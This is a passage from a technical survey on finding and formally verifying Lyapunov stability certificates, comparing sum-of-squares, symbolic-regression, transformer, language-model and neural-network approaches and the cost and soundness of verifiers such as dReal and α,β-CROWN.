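−dV/dt = 2a·x1² + (2c − 8a)·x1·x2 + 2c·x2⁴.

With z = (x1, x2, x2²), the matrix Q has 2a, 0 and 2c on its diagonal, and the entry for x1 and x2 is c − 4a. If a positive semidefinite matrix has a zero on its diagonal, the rest of that row is also zero, so c must equal 4a. Setting a = 1 gives V = x1² + 4x2² and −dV/dt = 2x1² + 8x2⁴.

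Only the ratio 4 works for a V of this form, so the set of valid coefficients has zero volume. A loop like that of Chen and colleagues could approach this ratio forever without reaching it. A V with an x1·x2 term would have a larger set of valid coefficients.

To prove the conditions only on a ball of radius r, the program searches for another sum of squares s(x) such that −dV/dt − s(x)·(r² − |x|²) is a sum of squares. Inside the ball, the subtracted term is never negative, so −dV/dt can't be negative either. Outside the ball, V may increase. Each added sum of squares makes the program larger, and its size also grows quickly with the number of variables. For a condition of degree 6, the matrix Q has 10 rows with two variables and 286 with ten.

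The method normally needs the system's equations. *Data-driven discovery of polynomial ODEs with provably bounded solutions* (2026) adapts it to systems known only from measurements by fitting a polynomial to the rate at which V changes in the data. In that case, the method produces only a candidate certificate.

### Evolving formulas and distilling them from networks

Older searches over formulas mostly used genetic programming. The program stores each formula as a tree, with operations at the branching points and variables or constants at the ends. It maintains a population of trees, randomly swaps and replaces parts of them, and keeps the highest-scoring trees. McGough, Christianson and Hoover applied an evolutionary search to Lyapunov functions in 2010. The number of possible trees grows exponentially with their size. Genetic programming alone failed when Zou and colleagues tested it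 on a six-variable system.

Feng, Zou and Shi (2024), in *Combining Neural Networks and Symbolic Regression for Analytical Lyapunov Function Discovery*, start instead by training a network with two hidden layers of 128 units on the violation loss. From time to time, their method, CoNSAL, samples the network's output across the region and passes the values to PySR, a genetic-programming package that returns a well-fitting formula at each level of complexity. CoNSAL differentiates these formulas exactly and looks for nonzero states where V or dV/dt is zero. States just beyond such a point often violate a condition, so CoNSAL adds those nearby states to the training sample. When it finds no violations in a formula, an SMT solver checks the formula.

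On a robot that follows a straight line, CoNSAL succeeded in 8 of 10 trials and a loop like that of Chang and colleagues succeeded in 3 of 10. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time. The experiment's design also favoured CoNSAL. Both methods used 128-unit networks, although Feng and colleagues themselves put the limit for SMT solvers at about 30 units. CoNSAL could use a network that large because it only had to verify the formula.

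Across seven test systems, CoNSAL succeeded in 60% to 100% of trials. It did worst on the pendulum and a small power grid, where failed runs often had the correct structure but incorrect coefficients. With incorrect coefficients, the pendulum's energy function fails as a certificate, because its sine terms cancel only if the potential and kinetic energy have exactly the right ratio, just as the SOS example above needed exactly 4. A formula that fits a network's output closely can easily miss that ratio.

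### A transformer trained on systems built backwards

A transformer trained on solved examples could propose a Lyapunov function V for a new system in seconds, but nobody had a large set of solved examples. Alfarano and colleagues generated one by choosing each V first and then constructing a system for which it is a Lyapunov function.

Take V = x1² + 2x2². The system that follows its steepest descent, dx1/dt = −2x1 and dx2/dt = −4x2, has V as a Lyapunov function, but V is too easy to read off. The program therefore multiplies the right-hand sides by randomly chosen squares, which cannot make V rise. Multiplying the second one by x2², for example, gives −4x2³. It then adds motion along the curves on which V is constant. The vector (4x2, −2x1) points along those curves, and adding x1 times this vector gives

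dx1/dt = −2x1 + 4x1·x2

dx2/dt = −2x1² − 4x2³.

V still decreases, with dV/dt = −4x1² − 16x2⁴, but few people would guess it from the equations.

Alfarano and colleagues built a million polynomial systems and a million non-polynomial ones in this way, with two to five variables each. For a new system, the trained transformer proposes 50 formulas and a verifier checks them. It almost always found a valid formula for polynomial systems built the same way but kept out of training. This result alone is weak evidence, because the transformer might have learned to undo the construction. It also succeeded on 73% of random polynomial systems that an SOS solver had already solved. Adding 300 solved examples of an easier, related problem to the million polynomial training systems raised this to 83%.

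The way a test set is built can determine the result of a comparison. Alfarano and colleagues wrote findlyap, a Python version of the Lyapunov routine in SOSTOOLS, a widely used SOS toolbox. Findlyap solved 15% of the polynomial systems built backwards, while their best transformer solved 99%.

They also tested systems that were not built from a known V. They drew 100,000 random systems of each of three kinds and discarded those with an unstable linear part. Their best models found a global V for 11.8% of the remaining polynomial systems with two or three variables, 10.1% of those with up to five variables, and 12.7% of the non-polynomial systems. On the two polynomial sets, findlyap found one for 1.1% and 0.7% of systems, respectively. The best neural tool, LyZNet, solved between 2.1% and 4.3%, though such tools look for a V on a bounded region and this test required a global one.

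These rates understate how well the searches do on stable systems. Many of the random systems may have no global Lyapunov function, though the number is unknown. Alfarano and colleagues also count a formula as wrong if the verifier gives no answer, so some valid formulas are counted as wrong. With a ten-minute limit, the SMT solver timed out on 17% of functions that were correct by construction.

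### Reinforcement learning on one system at a time

Zou and colleagues need no solved examples, because they train a new transformer from scratch for each system. In each round, the transformer generates 500 formulas using sines, cosines, addition, subtraction and multiplication. Each formula gets a reward of 1/(1 + L), where L is the violation loss, so a formula with no violations on the sample gets a reward of 1.

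The search needs only one good formula, so the program learns from the top 10% of each batch. In trials on a three-variable system with trigonometric terms, without genetic programming, this succeeded two thirds of the time, whereas learning from the whole batch never succeeded. In the full method, genetic programming refines each batch and the transformer learns to imitate the best results. This cut the training time on a six-variable system to about a third.

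To find counterexamples, the program runs a global optimiser that looks for the point where V is lowest and the point where dV/dt is highest. It samples 800 states around each point and another 800 across the region. An SMT solver checks the final formula.

In their main comparison, Zou and colleagues gave each method five trials per system, with a five-hour limit per trial. In six dimensions, they report 80% success for their own method and 0% for ANLC and FOSSIL 2.0. The 80% combines five, four and three successes on three systems, or 12 out of 15 trials. The average time on the slowest system was 18,094 seconds, just over the limit, so at least one of the 12 successes apparently exceeded it.

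The neural tools used very small networks, with 12 hidden neurons for ANLC and 6 for FOSSIL. Zou and colleagues chose these settings on one system with two variables and one with three, then kept them for the systems with six and eight variables. Larger networks might have represented a valid V, but the SMT solver might then have run out of time. The zeros are therefore evidence about small networks paired with SMT solvers, and only weak evidence about neural certificates that use other verifiers.

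The older methods were much faster than reinforcement learning on small systems. For polynomial systems with two variables, SOS took 0.77 seconds on average and reinforcement learning took 97 seconds. ANLC succeeded about half the time, and took 1.4 seconds when it did.

SOS can also handle sines if the user replaces them with extra variables and adds equations that connect these to the original ones. With this change, SOS took 20 seconds on the pendulum, while reinforcement learning took 288. On the three-variable system with trigonometric terms, the change added four variables and two equations, and SOS took 6,163 seconds, while reinforcement learning took 157.

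SOS found no certificates for polynomial systems with six, eight or ten variables. Zou and colleagues explain that restricting the conditions to a local region produced hundreds of terms, more than SOSTOOLS could handle. This is a little surprising, because a general quartic in six variables has about 200 terms and its matrix Q has only 28 rows, which is not large for a semidefinite program. If their condition was about that size, a better formulation might have worked.

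There is also no comparison with a simpler baseline. On the ten-variable system, the search succeeded in three of five trials and took nearly 18 hours on average. It returned the sum of the ten squared coordinates, a formula most people would try first.

### Searching every small formula

When any of these formula searches fails, a short V may still exist. Mitrai and Tang use a method that can rule out small formulas for a given set of data. They fix the depth of the formula's tree and use yes/no variables to record which operation, state variable or constant is at each node. Constraints require V to be at least |x|² at sampled states on simulated paths, and to fall from each sample to the next.

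A solver then searches by branch and bound. It first lets the yes/no variables take fractional values, which gives an easier problem whose best solution limits how good any actual formula could be. The solver then splits the problem by fixing one variable at a time, and discards a branch once this limit shows that it contains no better formula or no formula at all. Whenever the solver reaches a complete formula, the program checks Lyapunov's conditions over the whole region and can stop if they hold.

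On the system from the SOS example, the solver found no solution for trees of depth one or two. So no formula with seven or fewer nodes fits those data if it uses only addition, subtraction, multiplication and constants between 1 and 5. At depth three, the solver found 2x1² + 8x2² after 45 seconds.

When Mitrai and Tang asked for the formula with the fewest nodes, the solver returned x1² + 3.97x2² after 227 seconds. The coefficient of x2² has to be exactly 4. With 3.97, V rises at some states within about 0.008 of the origin, so a verifier that leaves a ball of radius 0.01 unchecked would have accepted this formula. The constraints did not rule it out because they use a limited number of samples and estimate dV/dt from the differences between them. When Mitrai and Tang instead capped the formula at nine nodes and asked for the fastest decrease in V, they got x1² + 4x2² in 20 seconds.

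More samples improve the approximation but slow the search. Going from 20 samples to 100 raised the solving time from 2 seconds to 206. No other method was run on the two test systems. Both systems have only two variables, so the results don't show whether the search would be practical on larger ones.

### Separating the terms from their coefficients

Once the terms of V are fixed, the coefficients are easy to find. If V = c1·b1(x) + … + cm·bm(x) with known terms bj, then V and dV/dt are both linear in the coefficients, so fitting the coefficients to sampled states is a convex problem. Fu and colleagues built their program, SLyM, around this fact.

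A small language model, Qwen3.5-2B, reads the system's equations and proposes up to 50 sets of terms without coefficients. For each set, an optimiser chooses the coefficients that minimise violations on up to 2,000 sampled states. The program rounds the coefficients, then checks the resulting formula over the whole region. If every proposal fails, a local search starts from the most promising ones and adds, removes or exchanges one term at a time.

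Fu and colleagues first trained the model on 30,000 systems with known formulas. They then ran it on new systems, collected 820 solutions that the local search had found after the model failed, and trained it again with those solutions added to the training data.

Separating the choice of terms from the fitting of coefficients greatly increased the number of systems solved. On 600 synthetic systems, a model with only the first round of training solved 153 when it wrote complete formulas and 297 when it proposed only the terms. Fu and colleagues also refitted the coefficients in the formulas from Alfarano's transformer while keeping the terms, which raised its successes from 141 to 263. So on many systems, the transformer had found terms that worked but had given them the wrong coefficients.

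### The 300-second comparison

Fu and colleagues gave every method 300 seconds per system on the same machine. The table shows how many systems each method solved.

| Test systems | Number | ANLC | SOSTOOLS | Alfarano's transformer | SLyM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published control examples | 109 | 63 | 68 | 41 | 92 |
| Polynomial, 2–3 variables | 200 | 23 | 85 | 43 | 111 |
| Polynomial, 2–5 variables | 200 | 20 | 89 | 38 | 107 |
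| Non-polynomial, 2–3 variables | 200 | 34 | not run | 60 | 108 |

On all 600 synthetic systems, SLyM solved 326, SOSTOOLS 174 and ANLC 77. Part of SLyM's lead over SOSTOOLS comes from 200 systems that SOSTOOLS cannot take as input. On the other 400, which are polynomial, SLyM solved 218 and SOSTOOLS 174. ANLC had the highest totals of the three neural tools, though FOSSIL solved more of the non-polynomial systems (49).

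SOSTOOLS was also fast, with all its successes coming within 3 seconds per system, so an engineer with a polynomial system loses little time by trying SOS first. SLyM passed every competitor's final number of successes within 7.4 seconds on the synthetic systems and 4.7 seconds on the published ones. These times exclude SLyM's 7.4 hours of training on one graphics card, or about 38 seconds for each of the 709 test systems.

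The published examples favour formulas because each came with one that someone had already found. A language model may also have been trained on some of those papers. Fu and colleagues kept the 109 systems out of their own training data, but they couldn't control what the model was trained on before that. They found that reordering and rescaling the variables hardly changed the result, with 90 or 91 successes against 91 in the matched control, which makes simple recall less likely. Their extra training isn't the main reason for the lead, since the original Qwen model already solved 78 of the 109 when it proposed only terms.

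It is less clear whether the synthetic systems favour formulas. Fu and colleagues say that they generated these systems as Alfarano and colleagues did, and they label them with the names of the three random test sets. But findlyap solved 23% of Fu's polynomial systems, compared with about 1% of the original random ones. Fu's systems don't look like the ones built backwards from a V either, because Alfarano's transformer solved 99% of those but only about 20% of Fu's polynomial systems.

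Part of the explanation may be that Fu and colleagues accept a V on a bounded region, while Alfarano and colleagues required a global one. More systems have a V on a bounded region than a global V. Including systems that are only locally stable would also hurt the transformer, which was trained on globally stable ones. Zou and colleagues found that it failed on all of their test systems that were only locally stable.

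In the original comparison, Alfarano's transformer solved at least ten times as many random polynomial systems as findlyap. In the newer test, findlyap solved 92 and the transformer solved 81, while SOSTOOLS itself solved 174. The original comparison probably made SOS look weaker than it is.

SLyM had another advantage on the synthetic systems because its training data included systems from the same families. Fu and colleagues removed exact duplicates, but a method trained on similar problems should still do better than one without such training. The original Qwen model solved only 126 of the 600 when it proposed terms, compared with 326 for the full program.

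In the neural counts, the 300-second limit covers both search and verification, so some of the failures may be valid networks that weren't verified in time. The counts are a fair measure of what a user gets in five minutes, but they don't separate how well networks represent V from how slowly verifiers check them.

At least 54% of the synthetic systems have a V within SLyM's ten-term limit that passes its checks, which gives a first estimate of how common short formulas are. Passing is not always proof, because the checks include dense sampling and a numerical search, which can miss violations, as well as SMT solving and interval bounds. Fu and colleagues report a single count for all of these checks, so some of the 326 formulas may still be unproven candidates.

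## What verification costs

Some of SLyM's formulas may still be unproven because proving a formula can take much longer than finding it. A verifier has to cover infinitely many states in finitely many steps. It can take anywhere from milliseconds to days, depending on how tightly it can bound V and dV/dt.

### Ruling out a region box by box

To prove that V never rises, an SMT solver such as dReal searches for a state where it does. It starts with the whole region as one box and computes a range guaranteed to contain every value of dV/dt on that box. If the top of the range is at or below zero, the box contains no violation and the solver discards it. Otherwise, the solver trims off any part it can rule out, splits the rest in two and repeats the test on each half. When no boxes remain, it has proved the condition on the region, up to a small tolerance and outside the excluded ball. It checks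 that V is positive in the same way.

The ranges come from interval arithmetic, which combines the lowest and highest values of each part of an expression. This often gives a range that is too wide, because the method treats each appearance of a variable as if it could vary independently. The pendulum's energy function is an example. Before simplification,

dV/dt = 2 sin x1 · x2 + 2·x2 · (−sin x1 − 0.1·x2).

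On the box where x1 and x2 both lie between 1 and 1.2, the first product is at most 2.24 and the second at most −1.88, so the solver can prove only that dV/dt is at most 0.36. Cancelling the sine terms first reduces the expression to −0.2·x2², which is at most −0.2 on this box.

With the unsimplified expression, the solver can discard boxes near the state (1, 1) only when they are narrower than about 0.07. Near (1, 0.1), where friction removes little energy, the limit is about 0.001. With the simplified expression, the solver doesn't need to split any boxes, because a square is never negative.

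These savings matter more in higher dimensions, because halving the width of every box multiplies the number of boxes by 4 with two variables and by 1,024 with ten.

### Checking a polynomial with sums of squares

If V and the system are polynomials, a sum-of-squares check can verify V without using boxes. This is a smaller problem than finding V, because V is already fixed and the solver only has to find the matrix Q for each condition. A successful check covers every state, but the method can't check a tanh network.

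Alfarano and colleagues measured how often each kind of verifier runs out of time on functions known to be correct. Extending the limit from ten minutes to an hour cut the SMT solver's timeouts from 17.4% to 5.9%, and the sum-of-squares solver's from 10.4% to 4.7%. Neither solver wrongly rejected any function. All of these functions were explicit formulas, so even an explicit formula can take more than an hour to verify.

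Zou and colleagues report a similarly wide range of verification times. They verified most of their formulas in milliseconds, including one with ten variables, but a formula for a power system with only four variables took 621 seconds. The ten-variable formula is just a sum of squared coordinates, so its quick verification is weak evidence about ten-variable formulas in general.

Zou and colleagues also compared the time for a single SMT check on a six-variable system. Their formulas, which had at most 20 symbols, were faster to check than the networks from FOSSIL 2.0, with one hidden layer of ten units, and ANLC, with two such layers. But the researchers timed one check per training round and averaged over the whole training run, which ends when a candidate passes, so most of the checks were probably on candidates that failed. A solver can reject a candidate as soon as it finds one bad state,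 but it must eliminate every box to prove that a candidate is valid. The comparison is therefore a fair measure of how long checks take in a training loop, but a weaker guide to how long a final proof takes.

### Bounding a network with linear functions

Unlike SMT solvers, α,β-CROWN was designed for neural networks. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how to apply it to control problems. Like an SMT solver, it splits the region into boxes, but it bounds the output on each box with linear functions of the state instead of a pair of numbers. This lets it keep track of quantities that vary together.

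A network with one unit shows the difference between interval arithmetic and linear bounds. Let F(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − x for x between −2 and 2, where ReLU returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. Interval arithmetic puts ReLU(x + 1) between 0 and 3 and −x between −2 and 2, which proves only that F is at least −2. But ReLU(x + 1) is never less than x + 1, and substituting this linear bound gives F ≥ x + 1 − x = 1, which is the minimum of F.

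The bound depends on the choice of line. Zero is also a valid lower bound for ReLU, but it gives only F ≥ −x, so the bound is −2 again. In general, the program may use any slope α between 0 and 1 for a unit whose input can have either sign, and it can adjust these slopes to tighten the final bound. The β in its name refers to further adjustable numbers that let the bounds account for splits on individual units.

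For a larger network, the program starts at the output and works backwards. At each layer, it replaces every nonlinear unit with a linear bound, using a lower bound where the unit's weight is positive and an upper bound where it is negative. The result is a linear function of the state, which is easy to minimize over a box because its minimum is at a corner. One pass takes about as much computation as a gradient, and a graphics card can process tens of thousands of boxes at once.

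α,β-CROWN usually looks for a violation first by following the gradient from many starting points, then tries to verify the whole region in a single pass. If neither step gives an answer, it splits the box, often along the variable that contributes most to the uncertainty in the linear bound.

The program accepts only boxes as regions, but a stability guarantee needs a sublevel set. Li and colleagues therefore have the program check that every state in a box around the sublevel set either lies outside the set or satisfies the decrease condition. They warn that checking whether V decreases on the whole box will probably fail even for a valid certificate.

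### Why dV/dt is the expensive condition

To check that a neural V is positive, a verifier only has to bound the network's output. To check dV/dt, it also has to bound the network's slopes and multiply them by the system's equations. α,β-CROWN does this by adding the chain-rule calculation to the network and treating the result as one larger function.

For the 151-parameter pendulum network, V contains 20 tanh units and no products of varying quantities. The slopes of V also involve the derivatives of those units and 10 products between derivatives in different layers. Multiplying the slopes by the pendulum's equations adds two more products and a sine.

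Products are hard to bound tightly. Suppose a and b are at least a0 and b0 on a box. The simplest linear lower bound on ab is b0·a + a0·b − a0·b0, which falls short of ab by (a − a0)(b − b0). This error can be as large as the width of a's range times the width of b's. In dV/dt, one factor is a slope that the verifier has already bounded loosely, so the errors compound.

If the certificate is the energy function, the verifier can cancel terms algebraically before computing bounds. It can't do this for a neural network that approximates the energy, so it has to bound the sum of two large, nearly opposite terms with an error smaller than the loss to friction, which is itself small.

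*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) reports separate verification times for the two conditions. The method trains two networks together, V and a controller, and requires V to decrease despite any disturbance up to a given size. The table shows times for the paper's own verifier on an Nvidia RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. V has one hidden layer of 128 tanh units.

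| System | State variables | V positive | V decreasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 0.31 s | 0.71 s |
| Cart with a pole | 4 | 0.35 s | 13 s |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | 0.79 s | 506 s |
| Robot arm | 8 | 9.05 s | 9.5 h |

Checking the decrease condition takes about twice as long as checking positivity for the pendulum and about 3,800 times as long for the arm. The decrease condition includes the controller and the disturbance as well as the gradient, so these ratios don't isolate the gradient's effect. The decrease condition is still the one that limits the method.

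### Larger networks and newer verifiers

In 2024 Lujie Yang, Hongkai Dai and colleagues applied α,β-CROWN to learned Lyapunov functions and controllers for systems that move in discrete steps. For these systems the verifier only has to compare V at one state with V at the next, so it doesn't have to bound a gradient. Zou and colleagues put the limit of that work at three layers of 16 units. They put the limit for SMT solvers at about 30 units in total, and the limit for mixed-integer programming, which represents each ReLU unit by a yes/no variable, at about 200.

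Later work has passed the limit of three 16-unit layers. Serry and colleagues, who also studied systems that move in steps, used two hidden layers of 30 units on systems with two variables. For a version of the Van der Pol oscillator, dReal took 402 seconds on a 24-core processor and α,β-CROWN took 358 seconds on an Nvidia H100 graphics card. For a small power system, dReal took 3,491 seconds and α,β-CROWN took 295. Most of the α,β-CROWN time was spent restarting the program during the search for the largest region it could certify.

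The four-variable power system needed a network with two layers of 50 units. dReal hadn't finished verifying this network after seven days, but α,β-CROWN verified it. The choice of verifier can therefore matter more than a moderate change in the size of V.

Another way to reduce the computation is to train networks that are easier to verify. The usual training loss penalises violations at sampled states. Certified training penalises the verifier's bounds over whole boxes of states, so it also favours weights that make those bounds tight. It can do this because linear bound propagation is differentiable. Zhouxing Shi, Cho-Jui Hsieh and Huan Zhang combined certified training with box splitting.

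The verifiers have also improved. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes an addition to α,β-CROWN that removes parts of the boxes it has already ruled out and tightens the bounds inside the network. On neural Lyapunov functions, this can cut both the problem size and total running time by more than half.

Wei and colleagues instead limit the network's steepness, which lets them bound its curvature. On each box, their verifier uses the condition's value and slope at the centre to estimate the condition across the box, then allows for an error that depends on curvature. That error shrinks with the square of the box's width, whereas a bound based only on steepness has an error proportional to the width.

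For a smooth condition in n variables checked to accuracy δ, the worst-case number of boxes grows as (1/δ)ⁿ when the verifier uses only steepness. Using curvature reduces the exponent to n/2. With eight variables, making the accuracy ten times finer then multiplies the worst case by 10,000 instead of 100 million.

Even so, the robot arm took 9.5 hours to verify on the graphics card. Neither dReal nor the same method on an ordinary processor finished within 12 hours. Restricting V to half the maximum steepness cut the time to 5.1 hours. Network depth was less of an obstacle. With three hidden layers of 128 units, the decrease check for the cart and pole took 78 seconds.

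α,β-CROWN checked that V was positive on all six of Wei and colleagues' systems, but it completed the decrease check only on the pendulum. On the other five it produced invalid numbers or an internal error. These failures were not timeouts, so they are poor evidence about how the program scales.

*Hyperlyve* (Wayment, Yarbrough and colleagues, 2026) uses the geometry of ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Each unit switches on or off across a flat boundary, and together these boundaries cut the region into pieces. V is linear on each piece, so the method in effect replaces one network with many short formulas. Checking that V is positive on a piece requires only its values at the corners. V's slopes are constant on each piece, so dV/dt is a fixed combination of the system's equations there.

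One network with 80 units and four state variables had 876,655 pieces. Hyperlyve checked them in 1,519 seconds on a machine with an Nvidia A100, while α,β-CROWN reached its two-hour limit without settling any of the conditions. Hyperlyve uses a sampling-based optimiser to search for the largest dV/dt in each piece, so its result isn't strictly a proof.

Their largest example by dimension has ten state variables and a network of 20 units. Hyperlyve took 115 seconds and α,β-CROWN took 740. But the system is ten separate copies of dx/dt = −x³, and the network has the same number of units and pieces as one that Wayment and colleagues give for |x1| + … + |x10|. If that is the function, then away from the points where a variable is zero,

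dV/dt = −|x1|³ − … − |x10|³,

and a person can complete the check in one line. The eight-variable arm is a more convincing test of scale, because its joints affect one another.

### What the extra computation buys

These results support the claim that formulas are faster to verify than neural networks, but on two-variable systems the difference between milliseconds and a second hardly matters. The advantage could be much larger with eight or ten variables, provided a short formula exists and its derivative, dV/dt, simplifies. If dV/dt doesn't simplify, verification can take minutes or hours, as the timeouts show.

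A fairer comparison would verify formulas and networks on the same systems, using both α,β-CROWN and an SMT solver. α,β-CROWN accepts sines, powers and products as well as network layers, so it can take a formula as input.

The comparison should also include the size of the certified region. Wei and colleagues compared their networks with a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard method that simplifies the equations near the equilibrium and computes a linear controller and a quadratic V. For the inverted pendulum, the certified region covered 23% of the box with the quadratic and 72% with the network. For the cart and pole, it covered 0.19% and 5.4%. The networks used a different controller as well as a different V, so not all of the gain comes from the form of V. But a quadratic that can be verified in a moment is of little use if its certified region leaves out most of the states an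 engineer needs.

### When the controller is a network

If the controller is a neural network, the network appears in dV/dt even when V is a formula, so network verification is still needed. A symbolic V makes the problem smaller because the verifier has to bound the controller's output but not the gradient of another network. Bounding a network's output is the task network verifiers handle best.

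The hanging pendulum's energy function V rises wherever a learned torque in the direction of motion exceeds friction, which is 0.1 times the speed. If the network outputs a torque of 0.01 near some state where the pendulum is at rest, V rises there at every speed between 0 and 0.1 in the direction of the torque. Preventing this requires the torque to be exactly zero whenever the speed is zero, at every angle. An ordinary trained network almost never meets that requirement, so the energy function will fail as a certificate even for many controllers that stabilise the pendulum well.

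The strict version, with the added term 0.1·x2·sin x1, tolerates a small torque away from the hanging position, which makes it much more useful with a learned controller. At an angle of 1, it still decreases at every speed if the torque is no more than 0.09 in either direction. The permitted torque shrinks towards zero near the hanging position, so the network has to be accurate there.

The verifier also has to track how the controller's output depends on the state. Suppose the network closely approximates k = −x2, which slows the pendulum. On a box where x2 lies between −0.1 and 0.1, k lies in about the same range. If the verifier uses only these two ranges, its upper bound on the controller's term in dV/dt, 2·x2·k, is about 0.02. But for k = −x2 the term equals −2·x2², which is never positive.

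*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) addresses this problem by bounding the network and the system's equations together. Its method, CLIPPER, can split either the state or individual network units when the bounds are too loose. CLIPPER proves that a system reaches a goal and avoids unsafe states within a fixed number of steps. This guarantee differs from a Lyapunov certificate, but the method has to account for the same interaction between controller and equations. Akinwande and colleagues say that existing solvers still can't handle the network sizes and nonlinear equations found in autonomous systems.

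This difficulty mostly doesn't arise in the symbolic benchmarks. The systems that Zou and colleagues tested, and the random systems that Alfarano and colleagues and Fu and colleagues generated, are defined by formulas and have no neural network controller. Their verification times therefore don't show how long it would take to verify a symbolic certificate for a robot with a learned controller.

An engineer could replace the network with a symbolic controller, so that the whole closed loop is a formula. Those studies don't measure how much performance the system would lose. Wei and colleagues' comparison with LQR gives a partial answer, because LQR produces a linear controller, which is a very short formula. They started each system from 200 states on the boundary of the region their network certified, and measured how long it took to settle near the equilibrium.

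| System | Linear controller (LQR) | Network controller |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 11.4 s | 9.7 s |
| Unicycle following a path | 4.2 s | 2.5 s |
| Cart with a pole | 5.6 s | 3.3 s |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 4.8 s | 2.0 s |
| Robot arm | 5.3 s | 5.6 s |

The network was faster on four of these five systems, but it used about 25% more control effort on the cart and pole and 13% more on the quadrotor. On a sixth system, with three variables, the linear controller failed to stabilise the system from 5 of the 200 starting states.

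These differences don't measure how much performance symbolic control loses in general. The starting states came from the network's certified region, and LQR is designed for behaviour near the equilibrium. On the pendulum, a linear controller trained with Chang and colleagues' method settled in 8.5 seconds, faster than the network. A longer formula might recover much of the network's advantage on the other systems, but it would lengthen dV/dt and could lose some of the savings in verification.

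## When a verifier's approval can be wrong

Numerical verifiers have approved false claims about neural networks. Even when an approval is correct, it may prove less than an engineer needs.

### What dReal's two answers mean

To check that V decreases, dReal looks for a state in the region where dV/dt ≥ 0. Its answer depends on a small positive number δ, which the user chooses. *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012) sets out the theory. "Unsat" means no such state exists. "δ-sat" means only that some state satisfies a weakened condition, here dV/dt ≥ −δ, so V may or may not rise there.

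The tolerance δ affects only the "δ-sat" answer. "Unsat" is exact for any δ, as long as the solver never discards a box that contains a violation. To guarantee this, the solver has to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. A bug in the rounding code could still make "unsat" wrong.

dReal can return "δ-sat", which suggests a violation, even when the function is valid. For the pendulum's energy function, dReal would search for a state where dV/dt is positive. There is none, because dV/dt = −0.2·x2². But dV/dt is zero whenever the speed is zero, so it exceeds −δ there for every positive δ. The theory then allows dReal to return either "unsat" or "δ-sat", and choosing a smaller δ doesn't change that.

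### The excluded ball

A strict V has the same problem near the equilibrium, where dV/dt approaches zero. For the pendulum's strict V, dV/dt is about −0.1·|x|² there. With δ = 0.001, the weakened condition holds at every state within about 0.1 of the equilibrium, so dReal may report a possible violation at any of them. Users avoid this by excluding a small ball around the equilibrium from the region. Shrinking the ball's radius to 0.01 requires a δ below about 0.00001.

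Abate, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks*, point out that excluding a small ball around the equilibrium from the check gives a weaker guarantee than asymptotic stability. Paths reach a neighbourhood of the equilibrium and stay there, but they may never converge to it. Wei and colleagues derive the size of that neighbourhood. Suppose V lies between p·|x|² and q·|x|², and decreases at every state farther than μ from the equilibrium. If the excluded ball fits well inside a sublevel set in the region, V falls until it is at most qμ². From then on, the state stays within μ·√(q/p) of the equilibrium.

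The factor √(q/p) is only 1.05 for the pendulum's quadratic V = x1² + 0.1·x1·x2 + x2², but it is 148 for the exponential V that Liu and Fitzsimmons gave for their cubic system. With the exponential V, excluding a ball of radius 0.01 would guarantee only that the state ends up within about 1.5 of the equilibrium.

The Lyapunov problems in the annual competition for neural network verifiers also leave out the equilibrium. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that each problem covers a ring of states where V lies between two randomly chosen values. A proof for the ring doesn't show how the system behaves inside it.

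### Closing the gap near the equilibrium

A second function can cover the excluded ball. Near the equilibrium, the system behaves almost like its linear part, dx/dt = Ax. If the linear system is asymptotically stable, it has a quadratic V that decreases along its paths. The terms that A leaves out shrink faster than the linear ones near the equilibrium, so V also decreases along the true system's paths there. A bound on those terms gives a radius within which this decrease is guaranteed.

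For the pendulum, replacing sin x1 by x1 gives, for the quadratic V above,

dV/dt = −0.1·x1² − 0.01·x1·x2 − 0.1·x2²,

which is at most −0.095·|x|². The true dV/dt differs from this by (0.1·x1 + 2·x2)·(x1 − sin x1). Since x1 − sin x1 has size at most |x1|³/6, the difference is at most 0.334·|x|⁴. The quadratic therefore decreases at every nonzero state within 0.53 of the equilibrium. Any path that another certificate brings within 0.5 must converge, so an excluded ball of radius 0.01 does no harm here. Serry and colleagues combine the two kinds of function in this way when they start from a small ellipse and extend it with a network.

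An engineer can also build the quadratic into the network. Let N be a smooth network, V0 the quadratic, and

V(x) = V0(x) + |x|²·(N(x) − N(0)).

The second term shrinks like |x|³, so V0 dominates near the equilibrium whatever the weights are. A verifier can then bound dV/dt divided by |x|², which stays below a negative constant instead of approaching zero. Both methods need a stable linear part. Liu and Fitzsimmons's cubic system has no linear part, so neither works on it.

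Abate and colleagues avoid the excluded ball by using networks whose units compute polynomials, such as squares, which an SMT solver can check exactly. They tried this on dx/dt = −x + xy, dy/dt = −y, the system that has no global polynomial V. A network with two squaring units, which is just a quadratic polynomial, passed on a circle of radius 100 after three rounds of training. Larger networks were harder to handle, and four of the five with two hidden layers ran out of time in timing tests at the same radius.

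Even an exact answer covers only the condition the solver checked. The path from (10, 10), for example, goes far outside that circle before it returns, so showing that V decreases inside the circle doesn't prove that this path comes back.

### Rounding errors

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits. In standard 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2⁵⁴ + 1 rounds to 2⁵⁴, so (2⁵⁴ + 1) − 2⁵⁴ gives 0 instead of 1.

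Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, built a small network around this error. In exact arithmetic, the network assigns some inputs to one class and some to another, but if the error occurs, all inputs appear to belong to the same class. They tested the network on MIPVerify, a mixed-integer verifier that is supposed to find a counterexample whenever one exists, using 8,500 combinations of settings with three solvers. MIPVerify wrongly reported no counterexample every time.

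Such large weights are easy to spot, so Zombori and colleagues spread them over 20 or 50 layers of ordinary-looking weights. With all three solvers, MIPVerify was still wrong about at least 92% of these disguised networks at the smallest setting and all of them at larger settings.

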